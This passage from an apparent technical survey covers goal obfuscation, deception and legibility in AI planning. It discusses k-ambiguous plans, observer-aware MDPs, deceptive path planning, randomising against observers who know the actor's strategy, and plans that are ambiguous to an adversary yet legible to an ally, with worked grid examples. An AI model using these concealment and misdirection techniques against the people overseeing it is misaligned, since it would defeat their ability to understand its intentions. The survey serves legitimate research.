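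The actor's plan for the real goal matches the decoy plan only in the symbols the sensor model describes. If loading the red crate takes longer than loading the blue one, an observer with a clock can tell the two actions apart even though both produce the report "something was loaded". The keystroke attack that Kulkarni and colleagues cited in 2018 also relies on timing.

The guarantee assumes the strongest possible observer, and people are much weaker. Sullivan, Porfirio and colleagues (2026) developed three planning strategies for hiding a robot's goal and tested how well people could identify it. Participants struggled to do so whether the robot used one of these strategies or an ordinary baseline. A secure algorithm may therefore add little when the only observers are casual human ones. It is mainly useful against an adversary with its own software.

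### Travelling to the same goal more than once

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that their procedure remains k-ambiguous however often the adversary reruns the algorithm, but their argument covers a single plan by the actor. If the actor pursues the same goal several times and chooses a new random set each time, the observer can compare the sets and eventually identify the true goal, because it is the only one that appears in all of them.

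We calculated the following figures ourselves for their experimental settings of five candidate goals and k = 3. We assume that the goals are equally likely at first, that the observer knows the goal has not changed, and that it can recover each set. Recovering a set may take up to 30 runs of the planner, because there are ten possible sets with three possible true goals each. At the average time for a Blocksworld sequence in the 2019 experiments, 30 runs would take about an hour.

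Each set contains the true goal and two of the four decoys, so there are six possible sets. After two journeys, the probability that no decoy is in both sets is 1/6, because the second set must contain exactly the two decoys missing from the first. After three journeys, each decoy has a 1/8 probability of being in all three sets, and these probabilities add up to 1/2. This sum double-counts the cases in which two decoys are in all three sets, which have a total probability of 6 × (1/6)³ = 1/36. The probability that at least one decoy is in all three sets is therefore 1/2 − 1/36 = 17/36, and the probability that none is 19/36.

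| Journeys | Probability that no decoy survives | Observer's chance of naming the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 56% |
| 3 | 53% | 76% |
| 4 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 94% |

The actor can prevent this by choosing its set once and using it on every journey to that goal. The observer then sees the same three candidates each time and learns nothing new. If the actor also travels to other goals, it should divide the candidates into fixed groups in advance and always use the true goal's whole group as the set. Otherwise the observer could learn which set belongs to which goal. With five candidates and k = 3, all five must go in one group, because any split would leave some goal with fewer than two decoys. The actor then needs plans that leave all five possible, which may be inefficient or may not exist.

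### What a larger budget buys

An actor with limited fuel or time may not be able to keep its goal fully ambiguous. *Resource Bounded Goal Obfuscation in Adversarial Environments* (Kulkarni, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) considers secure planning under such a limit. The more fuel or time the actor has, the longer it can keep its goal ambiguous. Chakraborti and colleagues credit this work with the definition of security for plans. They report that its method works for general planning problems and uses states equally far from several goals, but that its heuristic makes the planner incomplete, so it can miss a solution that exists.

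On the grid with candidate goals A and B and an observer who sees every move, the cells equally distant from both goals are those in the starting column. A budget of nine moves allows six ambiguous moves north. A budget of fifteen allows twelve, because the actor can spend six more moves going up and down the column. In either case, the last three moves reveal the goal. A larger budget keeps the observer unsure for longer but does not bring the actor any closer to B before the observer finds out. The procedure is secure up to the turn only if the actor would pace the column in the same way when heading to A.

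Bernardini and colleagues instead measure what the budget achieves as a distance, the upper disclosing distance of a jointly planned set of paths. The actor picks at random among the paths to its actual destination, and even an observer who knows the whole set cannot be sure of the destination until the actor is within that distance of it. They argue that earlier methods either fail once the observer learns the strategy or, like the 2019 algorithm, are secure only in settings that favour the actor because the observer's sensors confuse different states.

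To hide C = (0,-9) on the fully observed grid, some paths to A and B have to start by going south as cover. Making these paths longer lets an actor bound for C get closer to it before the observer can be sure of the goal. If the cover paths go s cells south before turning back, they take 9 + 2s moves, and the observer can be sure that an actor is bound for C when 8 − s moves remain.

| Longest path to A or B | Moves left when the observer can be sure of C |
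|---|---|
| 9 | 8 |
| 13 | 6 |
| 17 | 4 |
| 21 | 2 |

Every two extra moves keep C possible for one more move. Beyond 21 moves the actor gains nothing, because it cannot keep A and B indistinguishable any closer than two moves from the end.

The method guarantees only that another destination remains possible, not that the destinations stay equally likely. In the 21-move version, the only path to C goes south, while A and B each have one path that goes straight north and one that goes south first. If the three goals are equally likely at first, an actor that starts south is bound for C with a probability of 1/2, up from 1/3. To keep the probabilities equal, the actor would have to go south first on every journey, so reaching A or B would take 21 moves instead of an average of 15.

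Bernardini and colleagues computed this trade-off on larger maps. The path cost of hiding the destination fell sharply once the permitted disclosing distance passed a certain value, because lower-cost places to turn off became available. It also fell when the observer could see fewer places. Their algorithm took less than four minutes on average for grids of 200 by 200 cells with twelve destinations.

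Wang (2026), in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, studies a similar trade-off for continuous movement. An actor that steers steadily towards its destination reveals it, because its path converges there. The observer keeps a large sample of possible goals and updates their probabilities at regular intervals. The actor's steering command stays constant between updates, and each new command must, with high probability, keep a measure of information leakage within a permitted threshold. Wang then examines when the actor can meet this privacy constraint without straying too far from its course.

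### Observers who learn from past journeys

An observer without the planner can still collect examples of what the actor does. Cao and colleagues tested this on maps of up to 100 by 100 cells with five candidate goals. Their observer was a small neural network that they had first trained on paths by actors that were not trying to deceive it. In each of 400 episodes, the observer saw the first 40% to 60% of the actor's path and predicted its goal, then learned the true goal and the whole path and updated its model. After each episode, the actor learned what probabilities the observer had given to the goals.

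An earlier reinforcement learning method, which keeps several goals likely for an observer who compares costs, worked fairly well at first because the observing network had seen few deceptive paths. But its routes hardly changed between episodes, and the network gradually learned to recognise them. A method that adjusted the actor's behaviour after every episode also became less effective, because each adjustment responded to predictions that the network had already improved on.

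Cao and colleagues' own method adds another update every two episodes. This update changes the policy from which the actor starts adapting so that the policy will do well after the next round of adjustments, taking into account how the observer is likely to learn. Throughout the 400 episodes, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability under this method than under any of the others, though the paths were slightly longer.

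A fixed strategy can hide the goal even from an observer who has learned it, as long as the paths to different goals start the same way. Suppose an actor on the grid always starts by going six cells north, whether it is bound for A or B. An observer who sees at most 60% of a nine-move path sees no more than five of these moves, so it could study thousands of journeys without learning to tell the two goals apart.

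But the observer can learn how often the actor chooses each goal. If nine out of ten journeys end at B, an observer who finds out the destination each time will give B a probability of 0.9 before the next journey begins, and watching a secure plan will not change that estimate. The problem is worse if the goal never changes. Cao and colleagues' definition uses the same symbol for the true goal in every episode, which suggests that the goal stays the same. If so, an observer that remembered the goal would be right from the second episode on. Their observer is a network that adjusts its predictions gradually, so the results show how long an actor can mislead this kind of learner.

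They also tested the trained actors and observers in a pursuit. Pirates moved one cell at a time towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely and tried to intercept the actor. The pirates caught the actor more often as the observer learned from more episodes, whichever method the actor used, but the capture rate rose most slowly for Cao and colleagues' method.

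## One decision model for hiding and showing a goal

Cao and colleagues train their actor with a reward that depends on both what the observer believes and where the actor goes. The first models of this kind were for hiding a goal. In *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), Ornik and Topcu made the reward for an action depend on the observer's current belief. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* describes an example in which the actor is rewarded for entering a state only if the observer thinks the actor is somewhere else, and is penalized otherwise. In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), Miura and Zilberstein also use belief-dependent rewards for showing a goal, so the same model covers hiding and showing, and only the reward changes.

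### Adding an observer to a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for choosing a series of actions whose results may be uncertain. It consists of states, actions, an initial state, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

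On the grid, the states are the cells, each move leads to the neighbouring cell with certainty, and the reward is −1 per move until the actor reaches B. With γ = 1, all 84 shortest routes are optimal, each with a total reward of −9. The reward does not depend on what an observer might infer.

An observer-aware MDP (OAMDP) keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and adds three things:

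- A finite set of types, which are the possibilities the observer considers, such as goals, intentions or capabilities. On the grid there are two types, an actor bound for A and an actor bound for B.
- A belief function, which gives the observer's assumed probability for each type after any history of states and actions.
- A reward that may depend on this belief as well as on the state and the action.

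The belief function is the actor's model of the observer, so a plan that is optimal in the OAMDP may work badly on an observer who reasons differently. The model allows any function from histories to beliefs, including Ramirez and Geffner's recognition formula, which MacNally and colleagues used for transparent planning. However, the number of possible histories grows exponentially, so Miura and Zilberstein mostly assume a Bayesian observer, who updates its belief b(θ) in each type θ after every step:

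new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(a, s′ | s, θ)

The last factor is the probability the observer assigns to an actor of type θ in state s taking action a and ending up in s′. To calculate it, Miura and Zilberstein use a rule from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), who found that its results correlate well with people's own ratings of possible goals. The observer expects an actor of type θ to choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the highest total reward the actor could still get after that action and β measures how rational the observer thinks the actor is. With β = 1, the observer on the grid expects an actor at the start to go east with probability 0.44 if it is bound for B and 0.06 if it is bound for A. A move east therefore multiplies the observer's odds in favour of B by e², or about 7.4, as in the exponential formula of the earlier sections.

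With such an observer, the new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest step. The actor can therefore treat each state-belief pair as a single state, which turns the OAMDP into an ordinary MDP with many more states.

### Three rewards, three routes

Miura and Zilberstein obtain different behaviour by changing only the reward. For legible behaviour, they penalise the distance between the observer's belief and certainty in the true goal. They suggest rewarding belief in a false goal for simulation, and rewarding the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty, for dissimulation. With two goals, entropy in bits is 1 when the goals are equally likely and 0 when the observer is certain.

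On the grid, each of these can be written as a penalty that is zero when the observer believes exactly what the actor wants. After every move, the penalty is 1 − b(B) for the legible actor, 1 − b(A) for the simulating actor, and 1 minus the entropy for the dissimulating actor. The table gives the total penalties for three routes to B, with beliefs computed from the exponential formula. The last route goes three cells west and six north to A, then six east to B.

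| Route | Moves | Legible | Simulating | Dissimulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East first | 9 | 0.15 | 8.85 | 8.17 |
| North first | 9 | 3.14 | 5.86 | 2.32 |
| Through A | 15 | 11.35 | 3.65 | 11.83 |

Each of the three rewards favours a different route, which is also the best of all possible routes for that reward if the actor ignores distance.

Miura and Zilberstein's main example has uncertain results, which the classical planning model of the earlier sections does not allow. A robot stacks lettered blocks, and the observer knows that it will spell either ARMS or RAMS. Picking up a block always works, but a block placed on another falls onto the table with probability 0.1. Every action costs 1. The true word is ARMS, and the lowest-cost policy starts by unstacking the S. An optimal policy for RAMS also includes this step, so the observer learns little from it, and a robot hiding its word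 could safely start with it. The most legible policy puts the R on the A first. This costs more overall, but it makes the intention clearer because RAMS then costs more to spell than ARMS.

The same model covers other messages. Suppose the R block has an unusual shape and the observer is not sure the robot can handle it. If the types are "capable" and "incapable", a robot rewarded for the observer's belief in "capable" first picks up the R block and puts it down again.

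### Why the actor needs a task reward

An actor that cares only about staying obscure can do nothing. Miura and Zilberstein therefore say that the reward must include the underlying task. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, write this as a weighted sum:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × belief reward

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. On the grid, the task reward is −1 per move and the belief reward is the negative of the penalties above.

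A small task weight may not be enough to make the actor set off for B. With λ = 0.1, a dissimulating actor that goes north first and then east incurs a penalty of 0.9 for its nine moves and 2.09 for what the observer learns, or 2.99 in total. If it paces up and down the starting column instead, the goals stay equally likely and the penalty is only 0.1 per move. An actor that plans fewer than 30 moves ahead therefore never sets off. With a longer plan it does, because the total penalty for pacing would eventually be larger.

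The weight λ also determines how long a detour a simulating actor takes to mislead. The actor walks three cells west before going north if λ is below 0.035, two cells if λ is between 0.035 and 0.19, and one cell if λ is between 0.19 and 0.45. Above 0.45, it goes straight north and takes one of the shortest routes.

A legible actor can also fail to reach its goal. If it received b(B) as a positive reward after every move, it would do best to wander near B forever, because arriving would end the rewards.

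### Is hiding a goal the reverse of showing it?

If one model covers both, it is tempting to say that obfuscation is legibility with the sign reversed. One common measure makes this literally true. It weights the observer's probability for the true goal more heavily early in the journey. For an actor that reaches its goal after T moves:

legibility = Σ P(true goal | first t moves) × (T − t) ÷ Σ (T − t)

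The sums run over the moves t = 1 to T. A high score means the observer assigns the true goal a high probability from early on. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* takes this score from Dragan and colleagues and defines illegibility by replacing P with 1 − P. The two scores always add up to 1, so the least legible route is the most illegible.

However, the least legible route is not the most ambiguous one. The same paper has a separate score for ambiguity, which equals 1 when all the goals are equally probable throughout and falls as the true goal's probability moves above or below those of the others. The table gives all three scores for the grid.

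| Route | Legibility | Illegibility | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| East first | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| North first | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Through A | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

Reversing the sign of legibility selects the route through A, on which the observer is confident of the wrong goal for most of the journey. The ambiguous route, which goes north first, has an intermediate legibility score. The route through A scores almost as badly on ambiguity as the route that goes east first, because the observer is nearly certain of one goal on both. Reversing legibility therefore produces simulation, and dissimulation needs a separate reward.

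*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction in its formulas. It defines legibility as the probability the observer assigns to the true value of whatever the actor wants to show, such as its goal. It scores deception as the negative of the probability the observer assigns to the true model of the actor, and obfuscation as the entropy of the observer's beliefs.

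The distinction disappears when the observer only counts possible goals, as in the definitions of k-ambiguous and j-legible plans. The true goal always remains possible, so the observer can never become certain of a false one. A plan that is not ambiguous must be legible, so reversing the test for one property gives a test for the other.

It also disappears in a reinforcement learning method by Strouse and colleagues (2018), which Miura and Zilberstein describe. The method increases or reduces the mutual information between the actor's actions and its goals in each state, which measures how much someone who knows the actor's policy can learn about its goal from an action. On the grid, an actor that goes north whatever its goal reveals zero bits with its first move. An actor that goes east for B and west for A reveals one bit. So does an actor that always misleads by going west for B and east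 for A, because someone who knows this habit can reverse it. Minimising mutual information therefore produces ambiguity and never consistent deception.

Depending on the setting, a strategy for hiding a goal can produce the same plan as one for showing it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* includes a case in which the candidate goals lie in opposite directions and the actor has to cross the observer's field of view. The straight route is the most legible because it looks nothing like an efficient route to any other goal. The paper's ambiguous strategy, which minimizes time in view, produces the same route. Only heading for a decoy helps hide the goal, lowering the legibility score from 0.68 to 0.23.

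Another weakness of the time-weighted score is that it compares routes fairly only if a task cost or a fixed budget limits their length. Without such a limit, an actor can lower its legibility from 0.07 to 0.03 by pacing near A for ten extra moves before turning east, although it still reveals its goal over the same last few moves.

### Observers who know that the actor is aware of them

Hiding and showing a goal also have different effects when the observer understands the method. Most models of the observer, including the rule from Baker and colleagues, assume that the actor does not know anyone is watching. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), for example, the observer expects the actor to follow a near-optimal path to its goal.

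Miura and Zilberstein warn about this with an example of two goals, X and Y. An actor bound for X can go towards Y to mislead the observer, but an observer who expects the trick might infer that the real goal is X.

The scores on the grid change a lot if the observer knows the actor's strategy. Suppose an actor heading to A always takes the mirror image of the route it would take to B.

| Route to B | Legibility, unaware observer | Legibility, observer who knows the strategy |
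|---|---|---|
| East first | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| North first | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Through A | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A teammate who knows that the actor is trying to be legible can be sure of the goal after one move, which helps them both. An adversary who knows that the actor always visits the decoy first can also be sure after one move, so the most misleading route reveals the goal as quickly as the most legible one. The ambiguous route hides the goal almost as well even when the adversary knows the method, because the actor makes the same first six moves for either goal.

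An actor that wants to use the longer route against such an adversary has to randomise. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to go straight to its goal or visit the other one first, the observer cannot tell the goals apart until the actor reaches one and either stops or walks on. The journey takes 12 moves on average instead of nine. This resembles the random choice that protects plans against a replay attack.

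Sreedharan and colleagues also expect understanding to help a cooperative observer. People who know that the actor is trying to communicate may be more tolerant of inefficient behaviour, because they can attribute it to the attempt. This requires an extra level of reasoning, in which the observer thinks about what the actor thinks the observer believes. Sreedharan and colleagues leave this level out of their own framework.

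The observer in an OAMDP can be aware of the actor's tricks. Miura and Zilberstein say the actor can plan against a belief function that includes reasoning about those tricks. But someone has to supply that function, and it depends on the actor's policy, which in turn depends on the function. Solving for both together is a game theory problem, whereas the OAMDP treats the observer's way of reasoning as fixed.

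Explicit messages show the same asymmetry. In their 2024 model, Miura and Zilberstein let the actor send a message with each action, such as "green" when its goal is one of the green ones. The observer assumes that a message is true with probability α, false with probability ε and absent otherwise. In one example the actor moves north-east, which leaves three of five goals about equally likely. It then sends "green" to make one of the three less likely and "square" to make another less likely, leaving only the true goal likely. If it had sent "green" at the start, another green goal would have stayed likely, so it waits until its movement has made that goal unlikely.

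This works because the observer trusts the messages, with α larger than ε. An adversary who suspects deception has no reason to trust them. A message that is equally likely to be true or false does not change the observer's odds.

### Behaviour that fits none of the goals

An observer may also conclude that its whole list of goals is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues include this possibility by adding a special model to the observer's hypotheses, under which every behaviour has the same small probability, as if the actor moved at random. Explicability then means keeping the probability of this model low. Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to what the actor will do next. All the measures come from one set of Bayesian beliefs, but earlier definitions of legibility set the special model's probability to zero, and earlier definitions of explicability included only one explicit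 model of the actor.

The omission affects legibility. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that may be delivering coffee or post. To show that the robot is delivering coffee, the older definitions favour an extremely roundabout route, because it is even less plausible for post. If the special model is included, such a route makes the observer doubt that the robot is doing either. The researchers conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible.

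The same thing happens on the grid. Suppose the observer initially assigns 45% to A, 45% to B and 10% to an actor that moves at random. After three moves east, the observer assigns 96% to B. If the actor then continues four cells too far east, the probability of B falls to 11% and that of the random actor rises to 89%. Without the random actor, the observer would still be almost certain of B, and the legible actor would lose nothing by overshooting.

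Miura and Zilberstein found a similar effect in a maze with two goals. An actor rewarded only for being legible made a detour to the south to show which goal it was not heading for. When they added a random type and rewarded the actor for not resembling it, the detour became smaller.

The special model gives an actor another way to hide its goal. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an actor can confuse its observer either by raising the entropy or by behaving inexplicably. The actor that overshoots on the grid behaves inexplicably, but an observer with some reason to rule out random movement will again assign more than 99% probability to B.

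### How hard the model is to solve

Miura and Zilberstein prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer has a policy whose expected total reward over a limited number of steps reaches a given value. This holds as long as the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem and a program can evaluate the reward in polynomial memory.

Polynomial memory is enough because a program can search the tree of a policy's possible outcomes one branch at a time. The proof that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE turns a standard logic problem into an OAMDP. The logic problem asks whether a formula can always be made true by choosing the values of some of its variables, whatever values the others take. In the OAMDP, the actor chooses the values of the first group, and the others are set by chance. There is one type for each variable, and when a variable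 becomes false, the observer's belief in its type falls to zero. The belief therefore records all the choices, and the reward is 1 if the formula holds for the recorded values.

The second half of this proof uses a specially designed reward to show that no efficient method can handle every possible reward, unless PSPACE problems are easier than researchers believe. The particular rewards for legibility, simulation or dissimulation may be less hard.

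Miura and Zilberstein also consider problems in which each action has only one possible result and the policy may depend only on the current state. They prove that deciding whether any such policy reaches a given value is still NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. The proof uses a similar construction, in which the reward depends on whether the actor has given each variable the same value throughout.

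Miura and Zilberstein's PSPACE-complete result is compatible with the EXPSPACE-complete result of Kulkarni and colleagues for controlled observability, because the two measure difficulty against different descriptions of the problem. Miura and Zilberstein represent the problem with tables that have an entry for every state. Planning researchers describe states by facts, so a problem with 20 facts would need a table of more than a million states. Memory that is polynomial in the size of the table can therefore be exponential in the number of facts.

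Comparing each problem with its observer-free version is more useful. A tabular MDP with a limited number of steps can be solved in polynomial time, and adding a Bayesian observer makes it PSPACE-complete. Propositional classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and requiring a legible plan makes it EXPSPACE-complete. The OAMDP also has an observer who sees every state and an actor who plans over a limited number of steps, while a legible plan can be exponentially long.

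Miura and Zilberstein compare their model instead with the interactive POMDP, a general model in which several agents reason about one another with incomplete information. Its complexity is considered doubly exponential. They show that it reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

- The observer does not act.
- The actor knows how the observer reasons.
- The observer sees every state and action.
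- The actor sees every state.
- The reward depends on the observer only through its belief.

The first assumption fits hiding less well than showing. Miura and Zilberstein defend it with the example of a self-driving car at a crossing, where the car adapts to the pedestrian and not the other way round. A pirate or an assassin who acts on what they infer is not passive. The reward can penalise dangerous beliefs, but the model does not represent the attack or let the actor respond to it.

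### Experiments and approximate methods

Standard methods for MDPs assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, so Miura and Zilberstein could not use them directly. In 2021 they tested two search methods on the maze, the lettered blocks and a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. AO* builds up a solution piece by piece and finds the optimal policy if it finishes. They limited it to 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. UCT runs many random simulations and spends more of them on actions that have done well so far.

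In one version of the crossing, the pedestrian does not know whether the car is aware of them. The legible policy is to brake immediately to a complete stop. In the other version, the crossing is either near enough that the car must slow down or far enough away that it can continue. If the crossing is far away, the legible car accelerates, because accelerating would be inefficient for a car that had to stop soon.

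AO* did not finish in time on the legible maze or the first version of the crossing, but did better with the blocks, where it could rule out many options early. UCT found policies that the observer could interpret better than the ordinary optimal policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already optimal. Planning further ahead generally made the problems harder. The running times do not include calculating the Q values, which the observer model needs for every state, action and type.

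All of these tests rewarded legibility, explicability or a display of capability. Miura and Zilberstein illustrated dissimulation with the ARMS and RAMS blocks but did not include it in the comparison, so the experiments do not show how well the methods hide a goal.

UCT gives no guarantee about the quality of its policy after a fixed number of simulations. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two methods with theoretical guarantees. Both replace the continuous range of possible beliefs with a regular grid of points. Grid-VI updates the value of every combination of state and point, while Grid-RTDP uses estimates to concentrate on promising ones. When stopped early, Grid-RTDP performs about as well as the existing method without guarantees.

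The number of points grows quickly with the number of goals. If probabilities must be multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs about two goals but 1,001 about five, and each is paired with every state.

For problems with messages, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) use the same kind of simulation search as UCT. The actor chooses both an action and a message at each step, which creates many combinations, so they split the choice into two parts to reduce the work. Their problem with messages is also PSPACE-complete.

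### When the observer sees only part of the journey

The 2021 model cannot represent the sensors on which k-ambiguous plans depend, because its observer sees every state. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) removes this restriction. After each action, the observer receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the resulting state. The observer keeps a probability for each state the actor might be in and uses these to infer what it wants to know. The actor sees the state and knows which observations the observer has received, so it can track the observer's belief exactly.

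Lepers and colleagues also replace the fixed type with a target variable that can change at each step. The observer can then try to predict the actor's next action or position, or a goal that changes on the way. They prove that their model covers every OAMDP that uses the Baker rule and that it is still PSPACE-complete. So when a problem lists its states in tables, partial observation alone does not raise the complexity to the level of Kulkarni and colleagues' result.

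They solved the model with a version of HSVI, an algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower limit on the best possible value and simulates journeys to narrow the gap between them. HSVI normally relies on a smooth, convex value function, but here the value can jump when the belief changes slightly, so the algorithm has to store values for individual points. Each run stopped when the gap was at most 0.001 or after an hour.

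The tests took place in small mazes where the observer could see only certain cells. The table gives the average total reward of three policies, where higher (closer to zero) is better. The observer-aware policy takes the observer's belief into account, while the shortest-route policy ignores it. The observer expects the noisy policy, which follows shortest routes with occasional mistakes.

| Task | Observer-aware | Shortest route | Noisy |
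|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, goal on the left | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legibility, goal in the middle | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Legibility, unreliable sensor | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Predictable positions | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

Lepers and colleagues emphasise the large improvement over the noisy policy, but the gain in legibility is only 7% to 13% over the shortest-route policy, which is a stronger baseline. The gains in predictability are much larger, at 53% for actions and 71% for positions.

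The policies use the limits of the observer's view in ways nobody programmed. With the goal on the left, the actor appears in the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before continuing along a hidden path. It does this only when the remaining path is long, because the observer would otherwise stay uncertain for many steps. In a smaller maze, the actor avoids a cell where the observer would expect to see it if its goal were the middle one, which lowers the probability the observer assigns to that goal. When the sensor detects the actor only half the time, the actor takes a longer path with more visible cells.

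An actor trying to be understood can also fail to do its task. In one test, an actor rewarded only for predictable actions kept moving down against a wall in a hidden cell. The observer believed it was elsewhere and kept correctly predicting "down". The actor never reached its goal until Lepers and colleagues added a small penalty for each move.

The extension allows rewards for hiding, but Lepers and colleagues discuss them only briefly in an appendix and do not test them. They name the same two difficulties as before, that the actor may do nothing and that the observer is assumed not to suspect a trick. Dropping this assumption would require game theory, which they consider outside the scope of their paper.

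In principle, the model could express k-ambiguity. The noisy policy gives every action some probability, so a goal keeps a probability above zero exactly when some plan for it fits the observations. Rewarding the actor for ending with at least k goals above zero would therefore favor k-ambiguous plans, provided that the final observation does not reveal where the actor stopped. This condition fails in the mazes that Lepers and colleagues tested, because the observer always sees the actor arrive at its goal.

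## Hiding a goal from one observer while showing it to another

Many actors have friends and enemies watching at the same time. A footballer who feints past an opponent, for example, still wants a teammate to know where the ball is going. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), who give this example in *Balancing Goal Obfuscation and Goal Legibility*, call this the mixed-observer controlled observability planning problem. The actor carries out a single plan, which should be k-ambiguous to an adversary and j-legible to an ally. Kulkarni and colleagues published a short version of the paper at the AAMAS conference in 2020.

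Each observer has its own sensor model and initial belief, and updates that belief using the same rule as in the single-observer case. The actor knows both sensor models. Neither observer knows the true goal.

If both observers had the same sensor and the same initial belief, every plan would leave them with the same final belief, so the actor could not hide its goal from its enemy without also hiding it from its friend. The problem has a useful solution only if the observers differ in what they see or in what they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues say these differences typically come from earlier communication, background knowledge and sensing ability.

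A difference in prior knowledge can be enough to hide a goal from one observer while showing it to another. Suppose an ally and an adversary both see the direction of every move on the grid, but only the ally knows that the actor started at (0,0). The adversary thinks the actor started at either (0,0) or (-6,0). After six moves north and three east, the ally knows that the actor is at B = (3,6), while the adversary thinks it could also be at A = (-3,6).

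### Two factories and one truck

Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a truck that has to deliver two packages. Factories 1 and 2 hold two packages each, so there are six possible pairs, each a candidate goal. The ally can tell which factory a package came from, but not which of that factory's two packages it is. The adversary sees only that the truck loaded a package.

If the truck takes one package from each factory, the ally is left with four possible pairs and the adversary with all six. If it takes both packages from factory 1, the ally knows exactly which pair it is carrying and the adversary still has six possibilities. To compare such plans, Kulkarni and colleagues define the goal difference:

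goal difference = (goals open to the adversary − goals open to the ally) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of candidate goals. The value is 1 when the adversary cannot rule out any goal and the ally has ruled out all but the true one. It is −1 when their positions are reversed. The first plan scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 and the second scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1.

The truck cannot freely choose between the two plans in the example, because they deliver different packages and so reach different goals. If its true goal is one package from each factory, as in four of the six candidate goals, it cannot use the second plan. It also cannot score more than 0.4, because the ally's sensor does not distinguish the two packages in each factory, which always leaves four possible pairs. With these sensors, how well the truck can serve both observers depends largely on its goal.

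### The two sensors on the grid

In one of their test domains, Kulkarni and colleagues give the adversary the familiar sensor that reports "vertical" or "horizontal". The ally's sensor reports "north-east" for a move north or east and "south-west" for a move south or west. Each sensor has two symbols, so neither is finer than the other, but they reveal different information. The ally can subtract the number of "south-west" symbols from the number of "north-east" ones to get the sum of the actor's two coordinates.

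After six moves north and three east, the ally has received nine "north-east" symbols. Its belief contains the ten cells from (0,9) to (9,0) whose coordinates add up to nine. These include B but not A, whose coordinates add up to three. The adversary's belief contains 28 cells, including A and B. With A and B as the only candidates, the goal difference is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, and all 84 shortest routes give this value.

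The result depends heavily on which other goals are candidates. The table uses the candidates C = (0,-9), P = (5,4) and Q = (1,8) from the earlier examples and adds M = (-1,10). The true goal is always B. With three candidates, the divisor n − 1 is 2.

| Candidates | Plan | Open to the adversary | Open to the ally | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 north, 3 east | A, B | B | 1 |
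| A, B, C | 6 north, 3 east | A, B | B | 0.5 |
| B, P, Q | 6 north, 3 east | B | B, P, Q | −1 |
| A, B, M | 6 north, 3 east | A, B | B | 0.5 |
| A, B, M | 8 north, 2 south, 3 east | A, B, M | B, M | 0.5 |

The third row is the worst possible case. B, P and Q each have coordinates that add up to nine, so the ally can never tell these goals apart, while the adversary can count the vertical and horizontal moves and exclude P and Q. A longer plan of at least 13 moves would prevent the adversary from excluding any of the three as well, but that only raises the goal difference to 0.

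The last two rows show a trade-off. To keep M possible for the adversary, the actor must make at least ten vertical moves, and two of these must be south if it is to finish at B. Those two moves also make M possible for the ally. The actor can either leave the ally certain of its goal and the adversary with two possible goals, or leave the ally with two possible goals and the adversary with three. The goal difference is the same for both options, so it doesn't favor either.

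In 2019 Kulkarni and colleagues required a solution to leave as many goals as possible open to the adversary and as few as possible open to the ally. No plan does both when the candidates are A, B and M, so the problem has no solution under this definition. In the 2020 version, any plan that reaches the true goal counts as a solution, and the goal difference measures how good it is.

### An integer program

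Kulkarni and colleagues present two ways to compute such plans. The first is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. For each of a fixed number of steps T, the unknowns record the actor's action and state, the symbol each observer receives and the states each observer considers possible. Other unknowns record which candidate goals each observer considers possible at step T.

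The constraints make these values fit together. The actor must start in the initial state, take at most one action per step, follow the rules of the domain and end in a state that satisfies its goal. Each observer's belief must follow from its previous belief and the symbol it has just received. Among all plans that meet the constraints, the solver looks for the one that minimises

β × (goals open to the ally) − (1 − β) × (goals open to the adversary)

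The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the actor cares about its ally. With A, B and M as candidates, the solver picks the nine-move plan if β is above 0.5 and the 13-move plan if it is below. At 0.5 the two plans tie, and the objective amounts to maximising the goal difference. The 2020 version drops the weight and always maximises the difference. The user can also add constraints that set a minimum number of goals for the adversary or a maximum for the ally.

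The program's answer is optimal only for the chosen T. Suppose the candidates are B and a decoy at (-5,6). With T = 9, the actor cannot make enough horizontal moves to keep the decoy plausible to the adversary, so the best goal difference is 0. With T = 11, it can go one cell west and four east on its way north, and the goal difference is 1.

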